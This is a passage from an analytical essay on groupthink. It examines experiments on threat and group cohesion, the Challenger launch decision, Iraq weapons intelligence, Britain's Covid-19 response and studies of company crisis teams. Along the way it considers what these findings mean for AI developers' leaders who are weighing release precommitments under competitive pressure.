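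The last column shows that the researchers' check on the threat failed. Students who had a camera pointed at them did not, on the whole, report feeling more threatened than the others. The two conditions in which members felt most tense also produced the two worst sets of decisions, so nerves might explain the results. Turner and colleagues considered a version of this explanation, in which some arousal helps a group and too much harms it. They rejected it, partly because they thought the reports of tension didn't match the decisions and partly because a further analysis of felt threat gave it no support. The four averages do match the decisions fairly well, with higher tension going with worse decisions. But members answered these questions after the task, so they may have felt tense because they suspected they had done badly.

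The check on cohesion also failed, because members with name tags did not rate their groups as more cohesive than members without name tags did. Threatened members rated their groups as slightly more cohesive than unthreatened members did (6.08 against 5.71), which fits an old idea that outside danger makes groups more cohesive. If that idea is right, threat may help create the cohesion that makes threat harmful.

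### Repairing the cohesion check

Turner and colleagues ran Experiment 2 to test whether the name tags and lists had created any cohesion. They put 72 students into 24 groups of three, repeated the tags and lists, and then went straight to a questionnaire, which included questions about things like the lighting to hide its purpose. They also added two longer scales from other researchers, with more specific questions, such as whether members would socialise outside class or want to stay together for future projects.

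Cohesive groups scored higher on both scales, with 17.59 versus 15.16 out of 21 on one and 29.14 versus 26.5 out of 36 on the other. The two questions from Experiment 1 again showed no difference, probably because they were too crude to detect one.

The separate check is reasonable but limited. It tested other students, who had not yet worked together and were under no threat, so it can't show that the feeling of cohesion lasts through half an hour in front of a camera. Every group listed either similarities or differences, so the check also can't show whether listing similarities brought members closer or listing differences pushed them apart. The gap between the high- and low-cohesion groups was modest, and even the low-cohesion groups averaged about five out of seven per question on the first scale.

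### Threat with an excuse

In Experiment 3, Turner and colleagues gave all 41 groups, 123 students in total, the tags and the similarity lists, which were meant to make the groups cohesive. One set of groups worked without threat, a second worked under threat, and a third worked under threat but had an excuse ready in case they did badly.

The researchers also changed the threat. Members signed a release form for the tape, and the experimenter promised to block out their faces and showed them a photograph of an earlier group with black squares over the heads. The masking was meant to reduce each student's fear of personal embarrassment, so that the threat was mainly to the group's reputation.

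The excuse was background music played on a synthesizer. The experimenter warned that it would probably be very distracting and would harm the group's performance, and placed a sign next to the group so that anyone watching the tape would know the music was on. But in a pretest with 40 groups, those with the music did no worse than those without it.

| Cohesive groups with | Decision quality, out of 7 | Minutes taken | Threat felt, from 5 to 35 |
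|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 3.66 | 19.7 | 11.2 |
| Threat | 2.17 | 26.0 | 14.7 |
| Threat and an excuse | 3.68 | 28.6 | 15.4 |

Threat lowered decision quality by about a point and a half, and the excuse reversed the entire drop. This time, members' answers to new questions about how they felt about the setting also showed an effect of the threat.

Esser suggests that the excuse helped members cope with their stress. It may have, but it doesn't seem to have reduced the stress, since groups with an excuse reported at least as much threat as groups without one. This also counts against the idea that nerves explain Experiment 1, because equally tense groups in this experiment made decisions of very different quality.

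Janis described groups that agree too soon, so it is surprising that the threatened groups in this experiment took six minutes longer than the unthreatened ones and still chose worse solutions. As in Experiment 1, they were also less inclined to stop at the first acceptable answer. The other two effects of threat on the questionnaires, more rationalisation and less annoyance with dissenters, did not reappear.

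The main result is less certain than it looks from the averages. Turner and colleagues tested the threatened groups against the other two conditions combined and got a p-value of about 0.04. If the conditions were roughly equal in size, their figures imply that the 1.49-point difference between threat and no threat has a standard error of 0.82, so it would not be significant on its own.

Combining this experiment with Experiment 1, and weighting each by its precision, gives an estimate that threat lowers a cohesive group's score by about 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.1. The effect is probably real, but it could be trivial or very large.

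Experiment 3 included no low-cohesion groups, so it couldn't test whether the interaction replicates. The evidence that threat harms only cohesive groups, and helps the others, therefore comes from the 60 groups in Experiment 1. Experiment 3 also had no unthreatened groups with an excuse, so we can't tell whether the excuse cancelled the effect of the threat or would have helped any group that was nervous about the task.

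### Protecting the group's image

Turner and colleagues call their explanation for these results social identity maintenance. Once people think of themselves as a group, they want to think well of it. If something threatens that good opinion and they doubt they can deal with the threat, they start protecting the group's image, sometimes in ways that make the decision worse.

One way is self-handicapping, in which people who expect to fail set up an excuse in advance. M. L. Snyder and colleagues had shown something similar in individuals in 1981. After struggling with unsolvable anagrams that supposedly measured intelligence, people did worse on the next set, unless music they believed to be distracting was playing. The music gave them an excuse, so they didn't need to create one by performing badly. Turner and colleagues adapted this method for groups.

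They also reinterpret Janis's symptoms this way. Contempt for opponents resembles how people favour their own side once sorted into groups, and the illusion of invulnerability and collective rationalisation seem to be ways of making the group look good.

The prediction drawn from this account came true, and it doesn't obviously follow from Janis's theory, which counts in the account's favour. But nobody observed a group handicapping itself. It is hard to picture how three students discussing an assembly line would do that, and if it means making less effort, the extra six minutes are hard to explain. Another possible explanation is that the warning about the music spurred the groups to overcome an obstacle. Turner and colleagues think this unlikely because the music did not improve performance in the pretest.

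If Turner and colleagues are right, some of Janis's own remedies could backfire. Janis recommended a second meeting to air residual doubts, but they warn that a group worried about its image is more likely to defend itself there than to reconsider. They have much the same concern about devil's advocates, outside experts and competing teams, and think these remedies may help only if they reduce the threat to the group's image. This is plausible because an executive who attacks the plan is also criticising the colleagues who drew it up.

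The 1992 experiments did not test any of these remedies, so the warning is an inference. In *Social Identity Maintenance Prescriptions for Preventing Groupthink*, Turner and Pratkanis (1994) proposed that a good remedy should both reduce the pressure to protect the group's identity and stimulate intellectual conflict.

### Has anyone repeated it?

In *Preventing Groupthink Risk through Deliberative Discussion* (2014), Turner and Pratkanis, two of the original researchers, made all their three-person groups cohesive, threatened half of them, and gave half of them strategies for discussing the problem. The threatened groups made the best decisions of any condition when they had the strategies and the worst when they didn't.

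The 2014 experiment supports the claim that threat can harm cohesive groups. It also limits the earlier warning about remedies, because at least one kind of structured discussion evidently works under threat. People who feel threatened may be highly motivated and need a method for using that motivation. Like Experiment 3, the 2014 experiment had no low-cohesion groups, so it could not test the interaction between threat and cohesion again.

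A brief search turned up no replication by an independent team, which is a serious gap because the result depends on small samples and one problem. With about 15 groups in a condition, the average rises by a full point if four more groups happen to think of rotating the workers instead of removing Joe. We would learn more from an independent replication with a different problem and 50 or 60 groups in each condition than from any further argument about the original data.

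Later work on group identity doesn't fill the gap. In *Sticking to our guns*, Haslam, Ryan and colleagues (2006) argue that identifying with a group is one key reason people stay committed to its faltering projects. That fits the image-protection account, but it concerns persistence with an old decision more than the quality of a new one.

### Threat from a rival

The students in these experiments had no opponent. They were threatened with looking foolish in a training video, and they could escape this completely by making a good decision, since only the tapes of bad groups would be shown. But if a competitor is about to overtake an AI developer, a careful decision by its leaders, such as delaying a release, may make the threat worse. The leaders also have months to worry about it, a chief executive to please and a great deal of money at stake. Janis thought that possible financial loss might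 also produce groupthink, and Turner and colleagues left this to future research.

*Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* (Rempel and Fisher, 1997) comes closest to a test with rivals. Rempel and Fisher studied 31 groups of male college students in a long strategic simulation, where the groups disagreed about values and competed for scarce resources. They measured how threatened and how cohesive members felt at different points, and compared changes in those feelings with changes in how well each group solved problems. They did not assign anyone to be threatened.

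In the simulation, groups whose sense of threat rose sharply got worse at solving problems, whether or not their cohesion also rose. Groups with high and rising cohesion also got worse, regardless of how much their sense of threat grew. In the 1992 experiment, by contrast, threat or cohesion alone went with better decisions. If the simulation is the better guide to competition, even a divided leadership team might make worse decisions when a rival gains on it, and the case for writing rules in calmer times would be stronger than Turner and colleagues' results make it.

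There are good reasons not to rely on this finding. A group that is handling a conflict badly will probably feel more threatened, so poor handling may cause the sense of threat rather than result from it. Rempel and Fisher also based their scoring of problem solving partly on Janis's symptoms, so a group could score badly for showing those symptoms even if its decisions were sound.

A competitive threat may also be a threat to image. If a company's leaders are proud of being ahead, a rival's success also humiliates them, so the image-protection account should apply. It should apply less to leaders who see that success only as a commercial setback. Public criticism of a company's safety record might threaten its image more directly than a competitor does.

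The excuse effect suggests another use for precommitment. A team that falls behind because it followed a rule can point to the rule, much as the students could point to the sign about the music, and may think more clearly if it has less to fear from falling behind. This is a long extrapolation, since the music excused poor work on a puzzle and a rule would excuse a deliberate choice to stop. Leaders who release a model too early also have an excuse, because they can say the race forced them to. A public commitment may also become part of the image the leaders want to protect, which would make it harder for anyone on the team to say the rule is badly designed.

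## Challenger, Iraqi weapons and Covid-19 as later groupthink cases

Writers who find groupthink convincing usually point to real disasters, because students in a laboratory don't make decisions that could get people killed. Three of the best known are the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the American intelligence agencies' mistaken belief in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and Britain's slow response to Covid-19 in 2020. Janis didn't base his theory on any of them, so they help test how well it applies beyond the cases he studied. In each one, it matters whether a small, cohesive group made the decision, whether its members suppressed doubts or heard and rejected them, and whether another explanation fits the record better.

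### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The company made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, which were built in segments, with rubber O-rings to seal hot gas inside the joints. The forecast temperature at launch time was 29°F, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. NASA launched anyway. A joint leaked, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

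The Presidential Commission on the accident questioned the main participants and printed long extracts from their testimony, so the decision is unusually easy to follow. The engineers, in Utah, made their case by telephone to officials of the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA responsible for the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, because no earlier launch had been colder than that. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, and asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April.

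Thiokol's people then left the line for a discussion that was meant to take five minutes but lasted half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson walked up to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the damage on earlier flights. Both gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other vice presidents then agreed to recommend launching. When the teleconference resumed, Stanley Reinartz, the head of Marshall's shuttle projects office, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

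At Thiokol, the managers heard the dissent at length and overruled it. Boisjoly told the commission that he had had his say, and that he accepted management's right to decide after listening to an engineer. His silence at the end, when Reinartz asked for objections, still mattered a great deal because the Marshall officials couldn't hear the discussion in Utah, which was held on mute, and didn't know that the engineers still opposed the launch.

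People at Marshall also censored themselves. Ben Powers, a motor engineer, told his boss that it was too cold to launch, but the boss did not tell Hardy. Powers later explained that "you don't override your chain of command", according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center. Another doubter, Keith Coates, held back because he had no formal responsibility for the motor. Hardy had said, "for God's sake, don't let me make a dumb mistake", but he consulted only his senior advisers. These men seem to have deferred to rank, and there is little sign that they were protecting a pleasant atmosphere.

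Reinartz and Mulloy also look something like mindguards. At 11.30 that night they telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager in Houston's chain of command, to discuss ice on the launch pad and the ships that would recover the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy told the commission that the matter belonged to his level and had been resolved there. Cecil Houston, Marshall's manager at the launch site, suspected rivalry between NASA's centers, a feeling of "them" and "us" that made some things none of Aldrich's business. The omission may have been decisive, since the Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that the people in charge would have launched if they had known all the facts.

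Janis's cohesive group is much harder to find. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, reports that 34 people were on the teleconference, in three locations. They worked for a customer and a supplier who had argued for years about whether the joint met its specification. The Marshall officials did not know that Thiokol's most senior managers were in the room in Utah. The four vice presidents are a better candidate. They were a small group, cut off from everyone outside the room for half an hour, and Mason pressed them for a decision. But the testimony covers their duties and their reasoning about the seals, with little about how they felt about one another.

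### Scoring the commission's report

In *Groupthink and the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, Esser and Lindoerfer (1989) tried to quantify the evidence for the diagnosis. They searched the commission's report for every statement indicating that one of Janis's antecedents, symptoms or defects was present or absent, and scored 88 of them. About two-thirds were evidence of groupthink and one-third were evidence against it. During the 24 hours before the launch, the proportion supporting groupthink rose and then stayed high.

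Counting the evidence on both sides was better than picking out striking anecdotes, because it meant including the inconvenient evidence. But the commission's report was a problematic source for this count. The commissioners wanted to know why a warning had failed to reach the top of NASA, so they asked witnesses about silence, pressure and missing information, and printed the relevant answers. Such a report will contain plenty of statements that resemble groupthink whatever the real cause was. The rise in the last day may reflect the investigators' greater interest in the teleconference. Esser and Lindoerfer also did not code a successful launch for comparison.

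Several of Janis's elements did not appear in the statements. Turner and Pratkanis point out that Esser and Lindoerfer found little evidence of cohesion in the traditional sense of members liking each other. Esser and Lindoerfer had already answered this sort of objection by arguing that the overall pattern identifies groupthink, so not every element need be present. This standard is much looser than Janis's, which required practically all the symptoms.

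Moorhead, Ference and Neck in 1991 and Esser alone in 1995 later examined the same commission report without counting statements. Both studies concluded that groupthink was involved, but Esser's review shows how differently they reached that conclusion.

| | Moorhead, Ference and Neck 1991 | Esser 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedents found | Three: cohesion, insulation, promotional leadership | Six: all except homogeneity |
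| Symptoms found | All eight | Five: not invulnerability, belief in the group's morality or stereotypes |
| Decision defects found | Five: not the incomplete survey of objectives or the failure to consider risks | All seven |

The two studies disagree about three of the seven antecedents, three of the eight symptoms and two of the seven defects, although they used the same document as their main source. The disagreement about risks is especially odd, because most people would say the failure to consider a risk properly is what went wrong. Both studies also list cohesion as present, even though Esser, who wrote one of them, had found little sign of mutual liking six years earlier. He may have meant another kind of cohesion, such as pride in the shuttle program, but nearly any large organisation with a mission would be cohesive in that sense.

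Moorhead and his colleagues also proposed giving time pressure a bigger role in the theory. This seems plausible for Challenger, where the engineers had an afternoon to prepare their charts. But McCauley, and separately Tetlock and colleagues, compared political decisions and found no support for it.

### Vaughan's alternative: a standard that slipped

Groupthink was the dominant explanation of the Challenger accident among social scientists until 1996, according to the magazine Astronomy. That year the sociologist Diane Vaughan published a very different account, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which argued that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. *Risk in the Rules*, by Davies, reported that she had spent about nine years on the research, much of it on NASA's documents from the years before the accident. She concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules,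 and that the problem was how their idea of an acceptable risk had changed.

The change took almost a decade. In a pressure test in 1977, the joint opened under load, although the designers had expected it to close, and both O-rings leaked. Two Marshall engineers, Leon Ray and John Miller, called for a redesign and warned of a catastrophic failure. Thiokol's engineers blamed the test's repeated pressure cycles. Marshall's managers sided with Thiokol, mainly because every firing of a complete motor had gone well.

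On early shuttle flights, some boosters came back with eroded O-rings or with soot beyond the first seal. Engineers studied each case, concluded that the seal still had some margin, adjusted something and flew again. The shuttle kept returning, so the fixes seemed to work. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Mulloy said afterwards that because people expected erosion, they no longer considered it an anomaly to resolve before the next flight. At the review on 15 January 1986 that certified Challenger as ready, he reported no anomalies on the previous mission, although O-rings had eroded on that mission.

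Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Her later article summarising the research, *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, describes how choices in an organisation take shape so that deviance "becomes normal and acceptable". According to PSNet's summary of *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), the second main cause she identified was that knowledge was held in separate parts of the organisation. The people who certified the flight never saw the internal Thiokol memos that expressed the most concern.

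Vaughan's explanation fits several facts that groupthink doesn't explain. The drift began years before anyone faced a deadline, involved many people who seldom met, and continued through hundreds of pages of careful analysis. Her account also helps explain the teleconference. By January 1986 the accepted position was that the joints were safe, so anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to produce new evidence. Boisjoly said the engineers had to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that launching was unsafe, the reverse of a normal review. Lund said the same, and admitted he hadn't noticed the reversal until days later. Marshall's managers denied asking for any such proof. Hardy had promised not to overrule the contractor, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch just by repeating its advice.

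The engineers also presented their evidence badly. They relied on the coldest previous flight, which had left jet-black grease between the O-rings, but Marshall's managers pointed to soot on another flight at 75°F. The argument centered on those two flights, and nobody plotted temperature against damage for all 24 earlier flights. Power to Explore reports that O-rings in these joints had problems on all four launches below 63°F, but on only three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference and the seven flights with damage were distributed at random, the four coldest would all be among them only about once in 300 times. Choosing the dividing temperature after seeing the data makes the pattern look a little stronger than it is, but a chart of all 24 flights might have changed the outcome. Even managers who welcomed dissent could have found the engineers' case unconvincing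 that evening.

Money is another possible explanation, and it resembles Kramer's argument about Kennedy and Johnson. Thiokol's contract rewarded cost savings and timely delivery with up to 14% of its value, and safety with at most 1%. NASA had also just invited other companies to bid for part of the work, so Thiokol's managers had reason to please their customer that January. The Presidential Commission concluded that they changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. But an accident would cost the company far more than a delay, and the vice presidents surely knew it. The incentives better explain why Thiokol put only five of its 2,500 engineers on the O-ring problem full-time than why its managers changed their recommendation.

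Defenders of groupthink can cite strong testimony from Mulloy, but he was using Janis's word for something very close to Vaughan's process. He told a Senate committee that NASA had got into "a group-think about this problem", and *Power to Explore* quotes him before calling the teleconference a classic case of groupthink. Mulloy went on to describe people who saw the problem, tested it and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and said that when they started down that road they were on the way to an accident.

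Two limits already in place before the Challenger launch are relevant to the design of precommitments. After an O-ring eroded badly in 1985, Mulloy imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row. The constraint failed because the man it restrained could set it aside privately; his superiors in the launch chain knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. The other limit was a temperature range of 40 to 90°F for the motor. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, argued that a launch below 40 would violate it. Mulloy answered that the 40 degrees referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was then 55. McDonald thought this reading "asinine", since so large a mass of fuel would hardly cool in several hours even at 100 below zero. This limit failed because it applied to a quantity that could hardly ever reach it.

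Vaughan's account gives a reason for writing rules early that doesn't depend on threat or cohesion. People who relax a standard in small steps, each with a technical justification, may not notice how far they have moved. A record of the original standard lets someone else notice. The record can't settle whether the original standard was right, though, and many of NASA's reviewers sincerely thought they had learned something that justified the changes.

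### Iraq: the analysts and the president's circle

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies reported jointly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. Inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program.

In July 2004, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that US intelligence agencies had suffered from a collective presumption that Iraq had active and growing weapons programs, which it blamed on a "group think" dynamic. Analysts had treated ambiguous evidence as conclusive and played down evidence on the other side. The committee identified four signs of groupthink: analysts examined few alternatives, gathered information selectively, felt pressure to conform or withhold criticism, and rationalised collectively. It added that the agencies had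 not used their own methods for challenging assumptions, such as teams assigned to argue the opposite.

Two of those four signs come from Janis's list of decision defects, and any theory of bad analysis would include them. The other two are symptoms of groupthink. But the people involved worked in more than a dozen agencies, some of them old rivals, and many had never met. They also disagreed openly in the October report. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Experts at the Energy Department thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for artillery rockets rather than for enriching uranium, and Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq's small drones were meant to spread germs. Policy-makers could read these dissents and mostly chose not to follow them.

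No agency dissented from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but some individuals doubted the evidence. Much of the case on biological weapons rested on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence was handling. The day before Secretary of State Colin Powell was to present the evidence to the United Nations, an American official who had met Curveball wrote to a colleague at the CIA and questioned his reliability. The colleague replied that the war was going to happen whatever Curveball had said. The exchange, which the Senate committee published, supports part of the senators' charge, because the colleague was discouraging criticism. But the reason he gave was that the people in power had already decided, and he didn't mention loyalty to a team of analysts.

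The political scientist Robert Jervis rejected the committee's diagnosis in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006). He pointed out that Janis's theory concerns small groups whose members interact closely and value their membership, not agreement across a profession, and that the committee had not shown such a group at work. In Jervis's view, the analysts reasoned from a sensible picture of Saddam Hussein. Saddam had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, he had hidden programs before, and he was obstructing inspectors even though the resulting sanctions were ruining his country, which was hard to explain if he had nothing to hide. So analysts interpreted each piece of evidence in light of what they already found plausible, then counted the pieces as independent confirmation.

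Jervis thought the analysts should have noticed how little direct evidence they had, and asked what they would expect to see if the weapons did not exist. But he argued that better analysis would probably have made them less certain without reversing their conclusion. In support of his view, intelligence services in countries that opposed the war, such as Germany, also believed that Iraq had the weapons. Pressures inside an American agency can't explain that, although the services shared sources, including Curveball, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Britain's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, found a similar gap in Britain, where neither the intelligence assessors nor the policy-makers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons.

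If Jervis is right, the remedy is to give somebody the job of working out the alternative. Making meetings friendlier to dissent wouldn't help much, because analysts can't voice doubts that haven't occurred to them.

Dina Badie (2010), in *Groupthink, Iraq, and the War on Terror*, applied Janis's theory to a different group, President George W. Bush and his senior advisers. She examined why they came to see Saddam Hussein, whom they had treated as a troublesome dictator in early 2001, as a threat to America's existence. Badie argued that the attacks of 11 September 2001 put them under the kind of stress that produces groupthink, and that groupthink helped to move Iraq into the war on terror. Her group is much closer to Janis's than the Senate committee's is. It had perhaps a dozen members, who met constantly and had just faced a severe external threat and a humiliating failure to prevent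 it.

Her case also compares much the same leaders before and after the threat arrived, which the sets of international crises don't do. But the attacks changed a great deal besides the leaders' state of mind. Americans became far more willing to support a war, and any president would have had reason to tolerate less risk from hostile states after seeing what 19 hijackers could do. Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, who ran the Defense Department under Bush, had already signed a public letter in 1998 urging President Clinton to remove Saddam Hussein from power. The attacks may have given them an opportunity to act on that view more than a new belief.

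The testimony about dissent is mixed. Powell privately warned Bush in August 2002 about the consequences of an invasion and persuaded him to go to the United Nations first, so the president heard at least one serious doubter. But Richard Haass, the head of policy planning at the State Department, recalled that when he raised his doubts that July with Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, she told him the president had made up his mind. George Tenet, then the CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that he knew of no serious debate in the administration about whether the Iraqi threat was imminent. Janis's theory and deference to the president would explain a lack of debate equally well.

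Of the three cases, Badie's argument is the most interesting for a theory of threat. Distinguishing it from rival explanations would require knowing whether advisers who doubted the case for war in the summer of 2001 sincerely changed their minds after the attacks or only stopped objecting. It would also help to know whether the change was greatest among those who spent the most time with the inner circle. Officials who felt the same fear but worked at a distance from the president would be a useful comparison.

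### Covid-19 in Britain

Dominic Cummings, formerly Prime Minister Boris Johnson's chief adviser, used the word groupthink 15 times when he gave evidence to Parliament about the pandemic, Aldag reports. He testified in May 2021, six months after leaving Downing Street on bad terms. He was trying to explain why the government had kept to a gradual approach in early March 2020 and ordered a national lockdown only on the 23rd. He also said he had come to think the official plan was wrong, but was frightened of pushing the prime minister to abandon it in case he was mistaken and many people died as a result. His reticence was self-censorship of a sort, but it was a fairly reasonable response to doubt about a technical subject, and he did speak up within days.

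In *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date*, published in October 2021, two House of Commons committees called the early decisions on lockdown and social distancing one of the most important public health failures in British history. They said the slow approach reflected a consensus between ministers and their official scientific advisers. They saw "a degree of groupthink" in this consensus and said it had made Britain less open to methods that other countries, especially in East Asia, were already using.

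Agreement is weak evidence of groupthink, because people also agree when they have read the same papers and trained in the same subject. The decision makers were not isolated from criticism either. More than 200 scientists signed an open letter in mid-March calling for stronger measures, newspapers covered the argument prominently, and the government changed course within about ten days. The complaint about insularity is more convincing. Britain's plans assumed an influenza pandemic, and advisers who start from influenza will tend to doubt that anyone can stop the virus spreading. Jervis found the same kind of shared assumption among the Iraq analysts.

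The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, made a related criticism in its first report, in July 2024, which covered the years of planning before 2020. Hallett found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, that advisers lacked the freedom to dissent, and that groupthink often undermined their advice. She recommended bringing in outsiders to challenge the plans. These criticisms are sensible, but the conditions were nearly the reverse of those Janis described. The planners faced no crisis or enemy, and much of the world thought Britain was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. If groupthink was common among them, external threat did not cause it, and a rule written in those calm years would have contained the same mistake about influenza.

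Hallett's second report, in November 2025, covers the decisions themselves. She judged the response "too little, too late" and described February 2020 as a lost month. Modelling suggested that locking down a week earlier, on 16 March, would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. She attributed the delay partly to misplaced confidence in the existing plans and to a failure by ministers and officials to grasp how urgent the situation was. She also found a toxic and chaotic culture at the center of government, in which the loudest people prevailed and others, particularly women, often went unheard. Dissent suffered in that culture, but the people in it distrusted and insulted one another, so it is hard to call them a cohesive group.

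The social psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury argued in the Guardian that blaming groupthink for Covid mistakes obscured the real reasons for bad decisions, which they located in political choices. Both had advised the government on behaviour during the pandemic, so they had some stake in where the blame fell, but events in the autumn of 2020 support them. On 21 September the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies recommended considering an immediate short lockdown to bring infections down. Johnson chose milder measures, including closing pubs at ten o'clock, and announced a second national lockdown on 31 October. He had heard the advice and rejected it, and he had the economy and a hostile section of his own party to consider.

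Groupthink might still describe some of what happened in March, when advisers and ministers agreed, but it can't describe September, when they disagreed. Using the term for the government's handling of the whole year obscures the difference between a prime minister who lacked good advice and one who declined it. Outside critics might have helped in March. By September the prime minister had already heard the criticism, and only a rule requiring him to act when infections reached a set level would have made much difference.

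### Choosing the group afterwards

In all three cases, people called the decision groupthink once they knew it had turned out badly. *Groupthink Theory* acknowledges that this is common. Applying the term in hindsight also lets writers choose who counts as the group. For Challenger, the group can be four vice presidents, 34 people on a telephone line or all of NASA. For Iraq, it can be the president's circle or the entire intelligence profession, and for Covid-19 in Britain, it has included everyone who worked on pandemic planning for a decade.

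Janis's mechanism doesn't extend to large institutions whose members don't know each other. People who meet every week may keep quiet to spare each other's feelings, but a rocket engineer in Utah has no such reason to keep quiet around a program manager in Houston who has never heard of him. Large institutions do have shared training, common assumptions, chains of command and standards that loosen over time, and each of these can silence or mislead people who have no personal ties.

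The looser usage probably survives partly because it spares individuals. According to an EBSCO overview that draws on McCauley, the idea of groupthink lets people criticise a poor decision without blaming any one person. The 2021 Commons report was easier for everyone to sign because it blamed groupthink rather than named individuals. Jeremy Hunt, one of the two chairmen behind it, had himself been health secretary from 2012 to 2018, while officials were planning for influenza.

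## Company teams facing a crisis

Janis's theory fits a small team better than a large institution, and small teams run most companies, but groupthink researchers have rarely studied business teams. *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations* (Choi and Kim, 1999) found only one earlier source of evidence from work teams, a 1982 article with three anecdotes about production and quality-management teams. The rest of the earlier evidence on groupthink came from politics or from students.

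### Thirty teams and their crises

Choi and Kim surveyed 108 employees in 30 teams at five large corporations. The teams worked in areas such as sales, planning and finance, and averaged 3.6 members. Each team first agreed on a crisis from the past year that had involved most of its members and had combined threat, surprise and time pressure. The crises included a fire at a petrol station, the sudden closure of the company's main bank, media reports of price cheating, and a competitor's new branch. Each member then filled in a questionnaire separately.

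The questionnaire had one statement for each of six groupthink symptoms and six decision defects. It left out two symptoms, stereotypes and mindguards, and one defect, the failure to reconsider rejected options. Members also rated how well their team had handled the crisis and how actively it had communicated and found resources, both within the team and with the rest of the company.

The six symptoms hardly rose and fell together, with an alpha of only 0.25 for the whole set. They should have done so if they had a single cause. Choi and Kim then ran a factor analysis, which looks for clusters of questions whose answers move together, and found two. One contained pressure on dissenters, collective rationalisation and self-censorship. The other contained belief in the group's morality and the illusions of unanimity and invulnerability.

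Choi and Kim named these clusters "concurrence seeking" and "group identity". Janis used "concurrence seeking" for the hidden pressure behind all the symptoms, so "suppression of dissent" is a clearer name for the first cluster.

People who are pleased with how a crisis ended may give rosy answers to every question. To reduce this problem, Choi and Kim split each team in two and compared one half's answers on one topic with the other half's answers on another. These are the resulting correlations:

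| | Decision defects | Team performance |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression of dissent | 0.44 | −0.19 |
| Group identity | −0.41 | 0.47 |
| Decision defects | | −0.21 |
| Dealings with the rest of the company | −0.13 | 0.56 |

Teams that suppressed dissent had more decision defects, as Janis predicted. But neither suppression nor defects had a statistically significant correlation with performance. Teams with a strong group identity had fewer defects and performed better. The strongest predictor of performance was how well the team dealt with other teams and with executives, perhaps because a team in a crisis needs outside help.

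Choi and Kim concluded that groupthink may benefit organisations, and that management textbooks should stop condemning it outright. They suggested that feeling invulnerable, united and morally right raises morale, which helps a team carry out a decision. They also questioned whether groupthink is a single phenomenon.

### Were the teams deluded or just confident?

The conclusion about benefits is the weaker one because of how the questionnaire measured the "illusions". For invulnerability, members rated whether they "were confident that we could produce high-quality solutions". For unanimity, they rated whether everyone completely agreed with the chosen solution. A competent team with a good plan would agree with both statements, so we can't tell from these ratings whether the confidence was justified or whether anyone hid a doubt. The survey links confidence and agreement to good results,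 but it doesn't show that illusions help.

Choi and Kim also acknowledge that teams that came through a crisis may remember themselves as more capable and united than they were. Splitting the teams in two doesn't solve this problem, since both halves knew how the crisis had ended.

The study is also too small to show that suppressing dissent is harmless. If the true correlation between suppressing dissent and performance were −0.3, a study of 30 teams would fail to detect it almost two times in three. The 95% interval around the observed −0.19 runs from about −0.52 to 0.18.

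Choi and Kim's doubt that groupthink is one phenomenon has more support. They call their two clusters exploratory, and the group identity cluster had an alpha of only 0.45, but the commercial questionnaire that Esser described supports the same doubt. Its overall alpha was higher, at 0.70, but alpha rises with the number of questions, and it had 40 to Choi and Kim's six. Both figures imply an average correlation of only about 0.05 between questions, so neither survey found much of a common cause behind the symptoms.

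The survey can't show what causes groupthink in a company, because every team had faced a crisis and nobody measured cohesion. Many of the teams also had little choice about what to do. After a fire or a delayed shipment, confidence helps people get the work done. It may be less useful to executives who are deciding whether to go ahead with a project.

### Top management in good times and bad

Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998), in *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams*, studied executive teams at seven *Fortune* 500 companies. They applied the Q-sort, a card-sorting method, to historical accounts of each team at two points, one when it was satisfying the constituencies that mattered to its strategy and one when it was not. Comparing each company with itself controls for many differences between companies, though some of the executives may have changed in between.

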